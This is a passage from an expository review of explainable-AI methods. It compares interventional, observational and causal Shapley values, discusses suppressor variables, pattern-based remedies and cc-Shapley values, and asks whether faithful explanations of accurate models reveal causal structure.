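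The choice can greatly change an explanation in practice. Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, a group of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other group according to their method, but lowered it the most according to the standard method.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object to the interventional rule on grounds that do not depend on which definition one prefers. The rule combines some values from one case with the rest from another, and when features are correlated, many of these combinations never occur. A lender's model might have to score a 20-year-old who has lived at the same address for 30 years. Training does not constrain the model's outputs on such inputs, so they may be arbitrary, and the attributions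 average over them. Deletion tests of faithfulness have the same weakness.

Frye and colleagues tested both kinds of Shapley values on synthetic data with 20 features, each a noisy reading of one hidden number that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. A detector learned to identify the outliers with 100% accuracy. An explanation passed if it gave those five features the five largest attributions. Interventional values failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while observational values failed far less often. The interventional procedure splices two cases together, which mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, so it was producing outliers and averaging the detector's outputs on them.

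This is better evidence than the earlier simulations because the right answer came from how the researchers made the data, not from either formula. It still assumes that the detector flags outliers for the reason that makes them outliers, which its perfect accuracy makes likely but doesn't prove.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned a copy to depend less on sex. The copy made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex was zero, but its observational values were much like the original's. Frye and colleagues consider the zero misleading, because the two networks make almost identical predictions and so must share nearly the same bias. A defender of interventional values could answer that the copy does not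 use the entry for sex, and that any remaining bias comes through other features. An auditor enforcing a ban on sex as an input needs interventional values, while one checking whether decisions still follow sex by some other route needs observational values.

Two models that agree on all real data always have the same observational Shapley values, even if they would behave differently on other inputs, but their interventional values can differ. An observational explanation therefore describes what the models have in common and cannot show how one of them would handle a new kind of case.

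As a model gets better, its observational values depend less on that particular model. Frye and colleagues show that once a model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, v(S) is the probability of the target given the features in S. They checked this on a drug-use survey, using a model that predicted whether people had taken LSD from whether they had taken ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible sets of features and used the Shapley formula to divide up the gains in accuracy. The result agreed with the observational values of the single original model. There is no such guarantee for a poor model, whose observational values mix patterns in the data with the model's own mistakes.

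### Three experiments on when each kind is useful

Some researchers see the dispute as a reason to distrust Shapley-value explanations altogether. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that these explanations generally fail to do what people want from them, and advise against using them outside narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to a prediction and non-zero for an irrelevant one.

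Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, disagree that having two kinds of Shapley value is a fatal flaw. They argue that interventional values suit people who want to understand a particular model, and observational values suit people who want to learn from the correlations in the data. In the linear models they studied, a feature's interventional value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average. Observational values spread these amounts among correlated features. For the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and the input (1, 1, 1), with every average at zero, the interventional values are 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, the observational values are 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

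The first experiment used health records from 25,535 people in an American national survey. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index, to predict death within five years. When they included body mass index among the features to explain, its interventional value was zero because the model did not use it, but its observational value was not, because it correlates with features that the model did use. Including it also reduced the observational values of those features.

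An observational explanation thus depends on which features the analyst lists, including ones the model never received. This is awkward for anyone who wants a given model to have a fixed explanation. But it could be useful, because an auditor could add a protected characteristic and see whether the model depends on it through proxies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the auditor could check correlations directly instead.

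For the second experiment, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by how much they added to the predicted risk, once with interventional values and once with observational ones. Then, starting from the top of each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values, one at a time, and recorded the change in the log odds of default (the scale on which a logistic regression adds up its features). The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

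No other ranking could have done better than the interventional one, because in a linear model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change in the prediction that comes from setting that feature to its average. The observational ranking sometimes put features near the top because of their correlations with other features, and changing these features did little. The experiment illustrates what interventional values are good for, but we can learn little from it about real applicants, who cannot change features such as their age. A change that lowers the predicted risk also may not make an applicant more likely to repay.

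The third experiment tested how well Shapley values identify true causes. Chen and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 plus some noise, so they knew the true causes. They then fitted a Lasso, a linear model trained with a penalty on coefficient size that sets many coefficients to zero. They ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using observational values and once using interventional values. Down to each position, the observational ranking included more of the 40 causal genes than the interventional ranking. Both did better than a random order.

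This happens because a Lasso tends to keep one of a group of correlated genes and drop the others, even if the dropped ones are causes too. A dropped gene has an interventional value of zero, but its observational value gives it some credit because it is correlated with the gene the model kept. Genes that cause nothing can get credit in the same way, so observational values will not always do better. In this experiment, recovering dropped causes helped more than crediting non-causal genes hurt, but the response was a simple sum of gene activities, and the result may not hold for real drug responses.

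Chen and colleagues then got a similar improvement without observational values by replacing the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a linear model with an additional penalty that tends to spread weight across correlated features. The Elastic Net's interventional values recovered more of the causal genes than the Lasso's interventional values, and about as many as the Lasso's observational values. Estimating the quantities needed for the observational values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

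This helps a biologist, who does not care which model points to the right genes, but not a bank, which cannot explain a refusal by fitting a different model from the one it used. The Elastic Net result also weakens the link between observational values and learning about the world, since interventional values worked as well when combined with a suitable model. Chen and colleagues think the best solution would be to rewrite models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two kinds of value coincide.

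### Causal Shapley values

Correlation alone does not show which feature influences which, and the observational rule shares out credit without asking. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third value function that does ask:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The term do(X_S = x_S) means intervening to set the features in S to the given values. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for changing the values entered into a program. Here it means changing the real features, which also changes anything they cause. For instance, making someone take up smoking would also change their lung function, but not their parents' smoking habits.

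For the model f = x₁ with the input (1, 1), the answer now depends on why x₁ and x₂ are correlated.

| Kind of value | Why the features are correlated | x₁ (used) | x₂ (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | makes no difference | 1 | 0 |
| Observational | makes no difference | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal | x₂ causes x₁ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Causal | x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Causal | something else causes both | 1 | 0 |
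| Causal | each affects the other | 0.6 | 0.4 |

When x₂ causes x₁, the 0.4 is an indirect effect, because changing x₂ in the world would change x₁ and thereby the output. When x₁ causes x₂, changing x₂ would not change the output, so its Shapley value is zero.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. Interventional values give the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn as for a 13-degree day in winter. Causal values take into account that 13 degrees is cool for autumn and warm for winter, because the season affects the temperature. Heskes and colleagues find this closer to how people explain things, since people compare what happened with what would have been normal.

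An asymmetric version averages only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If x₂ causes x₁ in the example above, x₂ gets 0.8 and x₁ gets 0.2, so the original cause receives the whole indirect effect. In this version, the values can change because of a causal link that has zero strength. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. Each feature has a Shapley value of ¼ when the output is 1. If an analyst declares that the first feature causes the second with a strength of zero, the asymmetric values become 0 and ½.

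Causal values need a causal diagram, or at least a partial ordering of the features, and people who explain models often have neither. Those who have one still disagree about how to use it. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that the asymmetric version denies a cause any credit for working together with its effects. They also think the symmetric version makes little sense when it sets an effect to a value that depended on its cause. Their alternative, DAG-SHAP, divides the credit among the arrows of the diagram instead of the features. They prove that it is the only method that satisfies four requirements, but the proof supports the method only for readers who accept all four. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also argues that measuring importance needs causal context, which matters particularly for suppressor variables.

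### What practice and theory favour now

Most people who use SHAP today get interventional values. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that the interventional rule dominates recent work and that the most widely used software applies it. They add that SHAP's original developers now recommend it because of its causal interpretation.

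Interventional values are also easier to compute for some models. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) showed that a computer can find exact interventional values in polynomial time for decision trees, linear regression and groups of trees that predict a number, meaning that the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. Exact observational values for the same models are NP-hard to compute when the distribution of the features comes from a finite dataset, so no fast general method exists unless P equals NP. For neural networks and groups of trees that vote on a category, exact values of both kinds are intractable.

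None of this answers the objection about impossible inputs, which reappears in recent theory as a mathematical condition. Whitehouse and colleagues use the interventional rule, usually associated with explaining a model, to explain the data. They apply it to the true relationship between the features and the target, which they estimate from data. Their method assumes that every spliced combination of features could occur in reality. No 20-year-old has lived at one address for 30 years, so the data contain no information about the outcome for such a person, and the method cannot estimate it.

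Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes feature attributions, rather than recommending one value function for every purpose. The checklist is meant to show readers which assumptions produced the numbers. For Shapley values, the most important assumption to report is the choice of value function, because a reader who sees only "x₂: 0.4" cannot tell whether changing x₂ would change the output.

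## Whether an important feature must be associated with the outcome

The dispute over Shapley values mostly concerned features that a model ignores. Suppressor variables are a harder case. A suppressor variable is unrelated to the target by itself, but the model needs it to cancel noise in another feature. Common explanation methods give these variables large attributions, and researchers disagree about whether this is a mistake.

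### A breakfast before a blood test

Martin and Haufe give a simple example in *cc-Shapley*. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. Glucose follows this formula:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrates are measured in grams eaten at breakfast, and diabetes is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the others. The noise has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Patients eat 60 grams on average, with a standard deviation of 25, and 15% of them have diabetes. The amount they eat is independent of diabetes, so learning only that a patient ate 110 grams leaves that patient's probability of diabetes at 15%.

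A good model should subtract the part of the glucose reading that came from breakfast. The best possible model computes the score glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates and converts it to a probability.

Suppose a healthy patient ate 110 grams of carbohydrates and has a glucose reading of 129, when the average reading is 115. Compared with the average, glucose contributes +14 to the score and carbohydrates contribute −0.4 × 50 = −20. These contributions are also the interventional Shapley values. The score is six points below average, and the predicted probability of diabetes is about 1 in 17,000.

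The −20 describes the model's arithmetic exactly. If the carbohydrate entry changed from 110 to 60 and the glucose entry stayed the same, the score would rise by 20. But a reader who took the −20 as a fact about diabetes would wrongly conclude that eating more carbohydrates at breakfast protects against it.

The model uses the carbohydrate entry to make its output independent of what people ate, so the statement that the output depends on breakfast needs qualifying. Substituting the formula for glucose into the score gives 85 + 40 × diabetes + noise, which has no carbohydrate term. If a patient actually ate another 50 grams, their glucose reading would be 20 points higher, and the model would subtract those 20 points.

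Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) that suppressor variables are common in real data. For example, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model would need the patient's age to judge whether a reading was unusual. Lighting can play the same role in photographs.

### The statistical association property

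*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) tested explanation methods on artificial data that contained such variables. Its proposed standard was that a feature can be important only if it is associated with the target. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property. A method has the property if, for every feature xⱼ and target y:

non-zero importance for xⱼ ⇒ xⱼ and y are not independent

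When a method estimates importance from noisy data, a feature counts as important only if its value is statistically significantly different from zero. The rule still allows a method to give zero to a feature that is associated with the target. By this standard, the −20 is an error.

The argument for the property is based on how people use explanations. A doctor might reject an accurate model because its explanation highlights something irrelevant to the disease. A biologist looking for causes could waste an experiment on a suppressor variable. Someone who wants to change the outcome, and not just the model's output, would get bad advice, since a patient who exaggerated their breakfast would lower the score but still have the disease. Haufe and colleagues therefore regard the property as necessary for all these uses, though not sufficient.

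Many popular methods can treat a feature as important even when it isn't associated with the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives exact formulas for a problem with two features. The first feature is the target plus noise, and the second, a suppressor variable, is correlated with that noise but not with the target. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, counterfactuals and both main kinds of Shapley value all give the suppressor a role in the explanation. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't help, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

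Simple models have the same problem. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism from linear models to additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. The formula glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrates is easy to read, as Rudin recommends, but the same formula could be the best model if carbohydrates had no effect on glucose and did protect against diabetes. A reader therefore needs to know something about the data to tell whether carbohydrates are protective.

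Most of this criticism comes from a group of researchers around Stefan Haufe in Berlin, who also develop the main remedies. Anyone can check their formulas, but the formulas cannot show whether people implicitly read "important" as "associated with the target", as the group claims.

### Why deletion tests miss the problem

Deletion tests of faithfulness give better scores to explanations that assign importance to suppressor variables. For the patient above, the model predicts "healthy" with a probability of almost 100%. Replacing the carbohydrate entry with the average, 60 grams, lowers this to 85%. Replacing the glucose entry with its average leaves it at almost 100%. A deletion test would therefore score an explanation that ranked carbohydrates first above one that ranked glucose first.

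Wilming and colleagues prove a more general version of this for their two-feature problem. Removing the suppressor variable, or shuffling its values among cases, increases the model's error whenever the features' noise is correlated.

These results correctly describe the model, but it is a mistake to use them as evidence that an explanation is correct for every purpose, including finding features related to diabetes.

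### Following the data is not enough

Observational Shapley values take account of correlations between features, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a feature can be correlated with other features without being associated with the target. The patient's probabilities of diabetes show how this happens.

| What is known about the patient | Probability of diabetes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% |
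| Ate 110 grams of carbohydrates | 15% |
| Has a glucose reading of 129 | 15% |
| Both | almost 0% |

A glucose reading of 129 is uninformative by itself because it is halfway between the average for healthy patients (109) and the average for patients with diabetes (149). If the carbohydrates become known first, they don't change the probability, and glucose then lowers it by 15 percentage points. If glucose becomes known first, the carbohydrates account for the whole 15-point drop. The Shapley value averages the two orders and gives each feature −7.5 points.

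Every probability in the table is correct. The problem arises at the step where glucose is already known. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate a large breakfast are less likely to have diabetes, because the breakfast already accounts for the reading. Statisticians call this collider bias. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two causes, and fixing its value creates an association between causes that were independent.

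Collider bias can also reverse the sign of the attribution given to a feature that is associated with the target. In a second artificial example by Martin and Haufe, a high body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two blood measurements. In the observational Shapley values, a high body mass index counted as evidence against diabetes. The statistical association property does not rule out this mistake, since body mass index is associated with the disease.

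### The watermark experiment

Irrelevant features other than suppressor variables also receive credit. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether image explanations depend on what a network has learned about a feature. They took 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, and made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of the dogs and half of the cats. The third had no watermarks.

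The networks trained on the first set relied on the clue. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph, was 0.92 when the watermark was also a clue in the test photographs. It fell to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the second set scored about 0.89 in both cases.

The explanations barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues used five attribution methods to compare the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area with the average for the whole image. The ratio was about 2 for test photographs with a watermark and about 1 for those without, whichever training set the network had used. The presence of a watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a clue or irrelevant in training explained only 2–3%.

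Explanations gave the watermark the most importance for networks trained without watermarks. These networks performed worse on watermarked photographs, so the watermark affected their outputs, and some of that importance may be faithful. The networks trained on the second set may also have used the watermark as a suppressor variable, to remove its effect from the picture underneath.

A further test is harder to explain in this way. The researchers reversed the numerical code for brightness, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels, and trained new networks. The pictures looked the same and accuracy was similar, but two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated Gradients also showed this reversal for networks that had seen watermarks in training. This is probably because such methods scale a pixel's importance by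 its value or by its distance from a baseline of zero, so the choice of code affects the explanation.

In a well-known earlier success for explainable AI, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a classifier that distinguished horses from cars. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through a network, highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but Clark and colleagues found that two versions of the same method highlight watermarks even in networks that have no reason to rely on them. Their experiment used one type of network and default settings for each method, so the methods might do better with other networks or settings.

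### What is right about crediting a suppressor variable

Leaving out the suppressor variable makes the model worse. In the breakfast example, the best model that uses both features misclassifies 1.5% of patients and misses 6% of those with diabetes, while the best model that uses only glucose misclassifies 5% and misses 21%. A clinic that stopped asking about breakfast because an explanation gave it zero importance would miss more than three times as many cases.

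Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, hold that when features are correlated, the right measure of importance depends on its purpose. One family of measures records how much accuracy a model gains from a feature when it already has all the others. Under squared error, several of these measures estimate the same quantity:

E[ Var( E[Y | X] | X₋ⱼ ) ]

Here Y is the target, X is the full set of features and X₋ⱼ is every feature except j. The expression measures how much, on average, the best prediction still varies when the other features are fixed. It is zero for a feature that adds nothing to the prediction beyond the other features, and positive for the carbohydrates. Du and colleagues recommend such measures for deciding which features to collect or keep.

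A different measure, proposed to explain how correlated features share a predictive signal, also credits suppressor variables. For example, suppose the best prediction is x₁ − 0.8x₂, where both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Then x₂ is uncorrelated with the target, but the measure gives it 32% of the total importance.

An auditor may also want to know about suppressor variables. If a lender is legally forbidden to use sex as an input, a model that uses sex only to remove noise from another feature still breaks the law. But Clark and colleagues argue that in predicting re-offending, it may be desirable to include race or sex solely to remove its influence. In both cases, the auditor needs to know that the model uses the feature and what it uses the feature for. An attribution of −20 shows only that the model uses the feature. An explanation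 for the patient could include both in one sentence: "The model took 20 points off because breakfast had raised the glucose reading by that much."

Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who wants to remove unused features needs a list of the features the model uses, and that no single explanation can serve everyone. But they object that methods designed to produce such lists are routinely promoted for other purposes.

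### Pattern methods

One remedy keeps the model and changes the question. A weight shows how the model combines its features to produce an output. The Pattern method, which Haufe and other researchers introduced for linear models in 2014, instead measures how each feature varies with the output in real data:

aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

Here ŷ is the model's output, Cov is covariance and Var is variance. In the breakfast example, ŷ is the score, which does not vary with what patients ate, so the carbohydrates get 0. Glucose gets 1, because the glucose reading is on average one point higher when the score is one point higher.

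The calculation needs a representative sample of data but no knowledge of causes. It still explains the model, because it uses the model's output rather than the target. A flawed model that subtracted only 0.2 × carbohydrates would leave some of the effect of breakfast in its score. The Pattern value for carbohydrates would then be about 0.4, even though carbohydrates are still independent of diabetes. This would violate the statistical association property, but it would also help the developer find a real fault. Haufe and colleagues therefore claim the property for Pattern methods only under certain conditions.

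Later versions cover more kinds of model. PatternGAM, from the paper on additive models, measures one feature at a time in a similar way. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) presents PatternLocal, which starts with a local surrogate such as LIME's, then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across real cases near the one being explained. This requires enough data near each case, and features that mean the same thing from one case to the next. A given pixel roughly meets the second condition in standardised brain scans, but not in holiday photographs.

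Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on artificial images in which a network had to recognise small block shapes against a noisy background. In some versions, neighbouring background pixels were correlated, which made them suppressor variables. PatternLocal generally assigned more of the importance to the shapes than other explanation methods did. But when the shapes could move and rotate against a correlated background, simple edge detectors did as well or better. The researchers also tuned each method's settings on images where they knew the right answer, which users of real data cannot do.

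Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, tried five ways of transforming similar images to make their pixels uncorrelated or less correlated, and then applied 16 explanation methods. On average, the best three transformations made the explanations almost as good as with uncorrelated backgrounds, but the benefit varied by explanation method.

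Decorrelating features does not always eliminate the credit a suppressor variable receives. In the example where the best prediction is x₁ − 0.8x₂, a standard decorrelating transformation reduces the second feature's weight from 80% to 50% of the first's. Each transformed feature is also a mix of the original features, so its importance can't be attributed entirely to the original feature it is named after.

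### When two features matter only together

Measuring features one at a time can miss features that jointly determine the outcome. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up, a rule called exclusive-or, and each switch is independently up half the time. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the probability that the lamp is on at 50%, so neither switch is associated with the lamp's state, even though the two together determine it.

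A method with the statistical association property must give both switches zero importance. Haufe and colleagues mention discovering complex interactions between genes as one purpose that requires the property. But if a disease depended on two genes in the way the lamp depends on its switches, a method with the property would miss both genes.

Perfect cancellation is unusual, however. If the second switch were up only 30% of the time, the lamp would be on 70% of the time when the first switch was up and 30% of the time when it was down, which is a clear association. In practice, the difficulty arises when cancellation is nearly perfect, because the association may be too weak to detect in a small dataset.

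Martin and Haufe try to keep such interactions while excluding suppressor variables. Their cc-Shapley values use the usual Shapley average, but replace each feature's contribution with:

E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

Y is the target, Xⱼ is the feature under study and S is the group of other features already known. As in causal Shapley values, do(S) sets the features in S by intervention, but here Xⱼ is only observed. This difference matters because setting a collider does not create the false association that observing it does.

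If a doctor set the patient's glucose to 129 with a drip, the reading would no longer depend on breakfast or diabetes. Learning about breakfast would then leave the probability of diabetes at 15%, so the carbohydrates get zero whether or not glucose is known. Glucose still gets −7.5 points, because a reading of 129 changes nothing by itself but lowers the probability by 15 points for a patient whose breakfast is fixed at 110 grams. Glucose therefore gets the credit for what the information about breakfast contributes.

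The attributions now add up to −7.5 points, although the probability fell by 15. Martin and Haufe accept this loss of additivity as a consequence of treating the feature under study differently from the others. Their values also describe the relationship between the features and the target, without reference to any particular model. A flawed model and a perfect one would receive the same explanation if they used the same features, so an auditor cannot use the values to find out what a particular model does.

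Other causal versions of the Shapley value handle the breakfast example less well. The causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give carbohydrates a negative attribution, because they explain the model's output. Another version measures only how changing a feature would change the target. It gives zero to glucose as well as to carbohydrates, since a high glucose reading does not cause diabetes.

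The method requires a causal diagram of the features and the target, and assumes that no hidden variable influences two of them. The number of feature groups doubles with each added feature, and each group needs its own trained models. A test on real measurements of eight proteins used a diagram that biologists had already established. The resulting attributions were closer to the importance of each protein by itself than ordinary Shapley values were, but nobody knows the correct attributions for those data.

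Martin and Haufe argue that analysts generally need this causal knowledge, and a variation on the lamp example shows why. Suppose the target is a secret one-bit message, either 0 or 1. A sender scrambles it with a random one-bit key, so that the scrambled bit is 1 when exactly one of the message and the key is 1. A model has to recover the message from the scrambled bit and the key. The key is independent of the message and only helps to undo the scrambling, so it is a suppressor variable.

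In both the lamp data and the message data, the target is 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1, and all four combinations of the features are equally common. The two datasets are therefore statistically identical, and so are the best models for them. When the target is 1, ordinary Shapley values give each feature ¼ in both cases. The cc-Shapley values are ¼ for each switch in the lamp data, but ¼ for the scrambled bit and 0 for the key in the message data. An analyst could not determine which of these answers to give from any amount of data, because the two cases differ only in what caused what.

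## Whether a faithful explanation of an accurate model tells us about the world

The lamp data and the message data have the same best model but different causes, so even a perfect explanation of that model could not establish what the second feature does in the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, make a similar argument about scientific machine learning in general. Researchers in fields from neuroscience to economics train a model on a phenomenon, explain the model, and present the explanation as an insight into the phenomenon. Oh and Jin say this last step always needs further support, no matter how accurate the model or how faithful the explanation.

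### The argument

The claims at issue are about a phenomenon's structure. Oh and Jin use this word for its causal, mechanistic or counterfactual organisation, which covers what produces what, by which steps, and what would happen if something changed. Regularities that merely help prediction do not count. The argument then runs as follows:

1. An accuracy test compares a model's predictions with real outcomes. It uses no information about how those outcomes came about.
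2. A faithfulness test compares an explanation with the model. It uses no information about the phenomenon.
3. Two models can therefore get perfect results on both tests even if only one of them works the way the phenomenon does.
4. No rule for combining the two results, whatever its weights or thresholds, can tell these models apart.
5. So the two results together cannot justify a claim about structure.

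Even if a researcher who makes such a claim is right, Oh and Jin attribute this to luck and do not count it as knowledge, because another researcher with equally good test results could be wrong.

Some tests of explanations use outside information, such as regions that experts have marked on an image. Oh and Jin reply that a match between the explanation and this information confirms the explanation only if the model already tracks the phenomenon, and whether it does is a question about the model's accuracy.

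### Three cases

The easiest case to detect comes from DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to diagnose Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the markers that distinguish left from right. The maps described the networks correctly, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the diagnosis. They no longer did at new hospitals, where the networks lost about half their performance. Recognizing that the markers, unlike the lungs, were not medical evidence required knowledge of where the images came from and what radiologists look for, which the maps did not provide.

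Tests at new hospitals cannot expose a shortcut that works at all of them. Oh and Jin suggest that one such shortcut may be the way staff position patients for the X-ray, which had a consistent relationship with the diagnosis in both of the study's datasets. Suppose one model relies on signs of disease and another on positioning, and the two agree for every patient anyone can find. Their accuracy scores will then be the same. Researchers could tell the models apart with a single sick patient positioned like a healthy one. If they can't find such a patient, they have to edit an image to create one, or find a ward where staff position everybody alike. Both approaches require knowing something about the disease or the positioning beforehand.

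In the last case, the model is right for every possible input. For example, suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two switches is up. One program could predict whether the lamp is on by looking up the switch positions in a four-row table, while another could count the raised switches and check whether the number is odd. Both programs would always be right, and each could have a perfectly faithful explanation of its steps, but neither explanation would describe the lamp's wiring.

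Many methods describe only how a model's output depends on its features, not the model's internal steps. If the model is perfect, such a description is also true of the world as a guide to prediction, but it can still mislead about causes. The best model in the breakfast example gives the right probability of diabetes for every combination of glucose and carbohydrates. A faithful counterfactual explanation might state that a lower glucose reading would have lowered a patient's predicted risk, but a doctor who lowered the reading with insulin would not have cured the disease.

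Developers could try to avoid the problem by allowing only models that match the phenomenon's causal organisation. A faithful explanation of such a model would describe some real structure. Oh and Jin accept this, but point out that the developers assumed that structure rather than learned it from the explanation. The model may also carry out each step differently from the phenomenon wherever the developers have not fixed the details.

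### How-possibly and how-actually explanations

The philosopher Emily Sullivan distinguishes how-actually explanations, which give the real causes of a phenomenon, from how-possibly explanations, which give causes it might have. Oh and Jin use this distinction to separate two readings of what scientists do with explained models. On the strong reading, an explanation of a model shows how the phenomenon actually works, while on the weak reading it supplies a hypothesis worth testing.

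Their argument rules out the strong reading when accuracy and faithfulness are the only evidence, but it does not show that models can never help scientists reach how-actually explanations. The weak reading also needs outside support, because a model may have learned an accidental pattern in its training data. A description of the model counts as a serious hypothesis only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems whose structure is known, or can be tested empirically.

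*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a study that did this the right way. Klein and colleagues trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreatic tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on two other cell types and on nerve structures. The explanations also led the researchers to measure distances in the tissue, and they found that islets, clusters of hormone-producing cells, were closer to fat cells in people with diabetes, after controlling for age, sex and body mass index.

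That difference in distance is a finding about tissue, and it no longer depends on the model. The researchers also suggested that signals from nearby fat cells might impair the islets. This is a how-possibly explanation, because the measurements do not show that such signals exist or harm the islets.

### Property descriptors

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, are more optimistic about learning from models and give a procedure for it. In their example, an imaginary researcher, Laura, uses real data from Portuguese schools to study how pupils' grades in mathematics relate to their grades in Portuguese, both on a scale from 0 to 20.

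Laura starts with a linear model, which predicts a maths grade of 10.46 for a pupil with an average Portuguese grade and adds 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese. If the relationship is a straight line, she can read the strength of the association directly from this slope, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91. A neural network that uses all the available features predicts better, reducing the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to the relationship between the two grades.

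Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the network can still represent the data as a whole. If training minimises squared error, the best possible model is m(X) = E[Y | X], the average target Y among cases with the features X. A good network approximates m, so a researcher can use the network to estimate anything that follows from m. Freiesleben and colleagues call a procedure for doing this a property descriptor and build one in five steps.

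Laura first states her question as the quantity E[Y | Xₚ], the expected maths grade of pupils with a given Portuguese grade Xₚ.

She then checks that the best possible model could answer the question. It could, because of a standard rule about averages:

E[Y | Xₚ] = E[ m(X) | Xₚ ]

To compute the right-hand side, she would take all pupils with a given Portuguese grade, find m for each, and average the results. This requires knowing how the other features are distributed among those pupils.

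The third step is to replace m with the trained network. Freiesleben and colleagues require the calculation to be continuous, so that a network close to m gives an answer close to the right one.

Laura next estimates the answer from a limited number of pupils by averaging the network's predictions for those with each grade. Some grades are rare, so she adds six copies of every pupil, with the Portuguese grade moved up or down by one, two or three points and every other feature unchanged. A pupil who scored 15 now also counts towards the estimate for 12. Her reason is that performance varies from day to day and teachers mark inconsistently. The estimate therefore depends partly on her judgement.

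Finally, she works out how far off the estimate might be. The network may differ from the best possible model, and the sample of pupils may be unrepresentative. Retraining the network and redrawing the sample many times shows how much the answer varies, which gives a confidence interval. The interval covers both kinds of error only if networks trained on many different samples would average to the best possible model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that nobody can test it.

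The estimated maths grade depends strongly on the Portuguese grade only between about 8 and 17. The confidence intervals are narrow in that range and wide outside it, where there are few pupils. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network rather than from the averaging.

Laura could have averaged the pupils' real maths grades instead. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend using a model when the features are easy to collect but the target is hard to measure or lies in the future, because the model can fill gaps in the data. They advise against it when another method would be more reliable.

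Some existing methods, including observational Shapley values, already work as property descriptors. Methods that combine parts of different cases into unrealistic ones do not, although an auditor can still learn from them.

### Regularities and mechanisms

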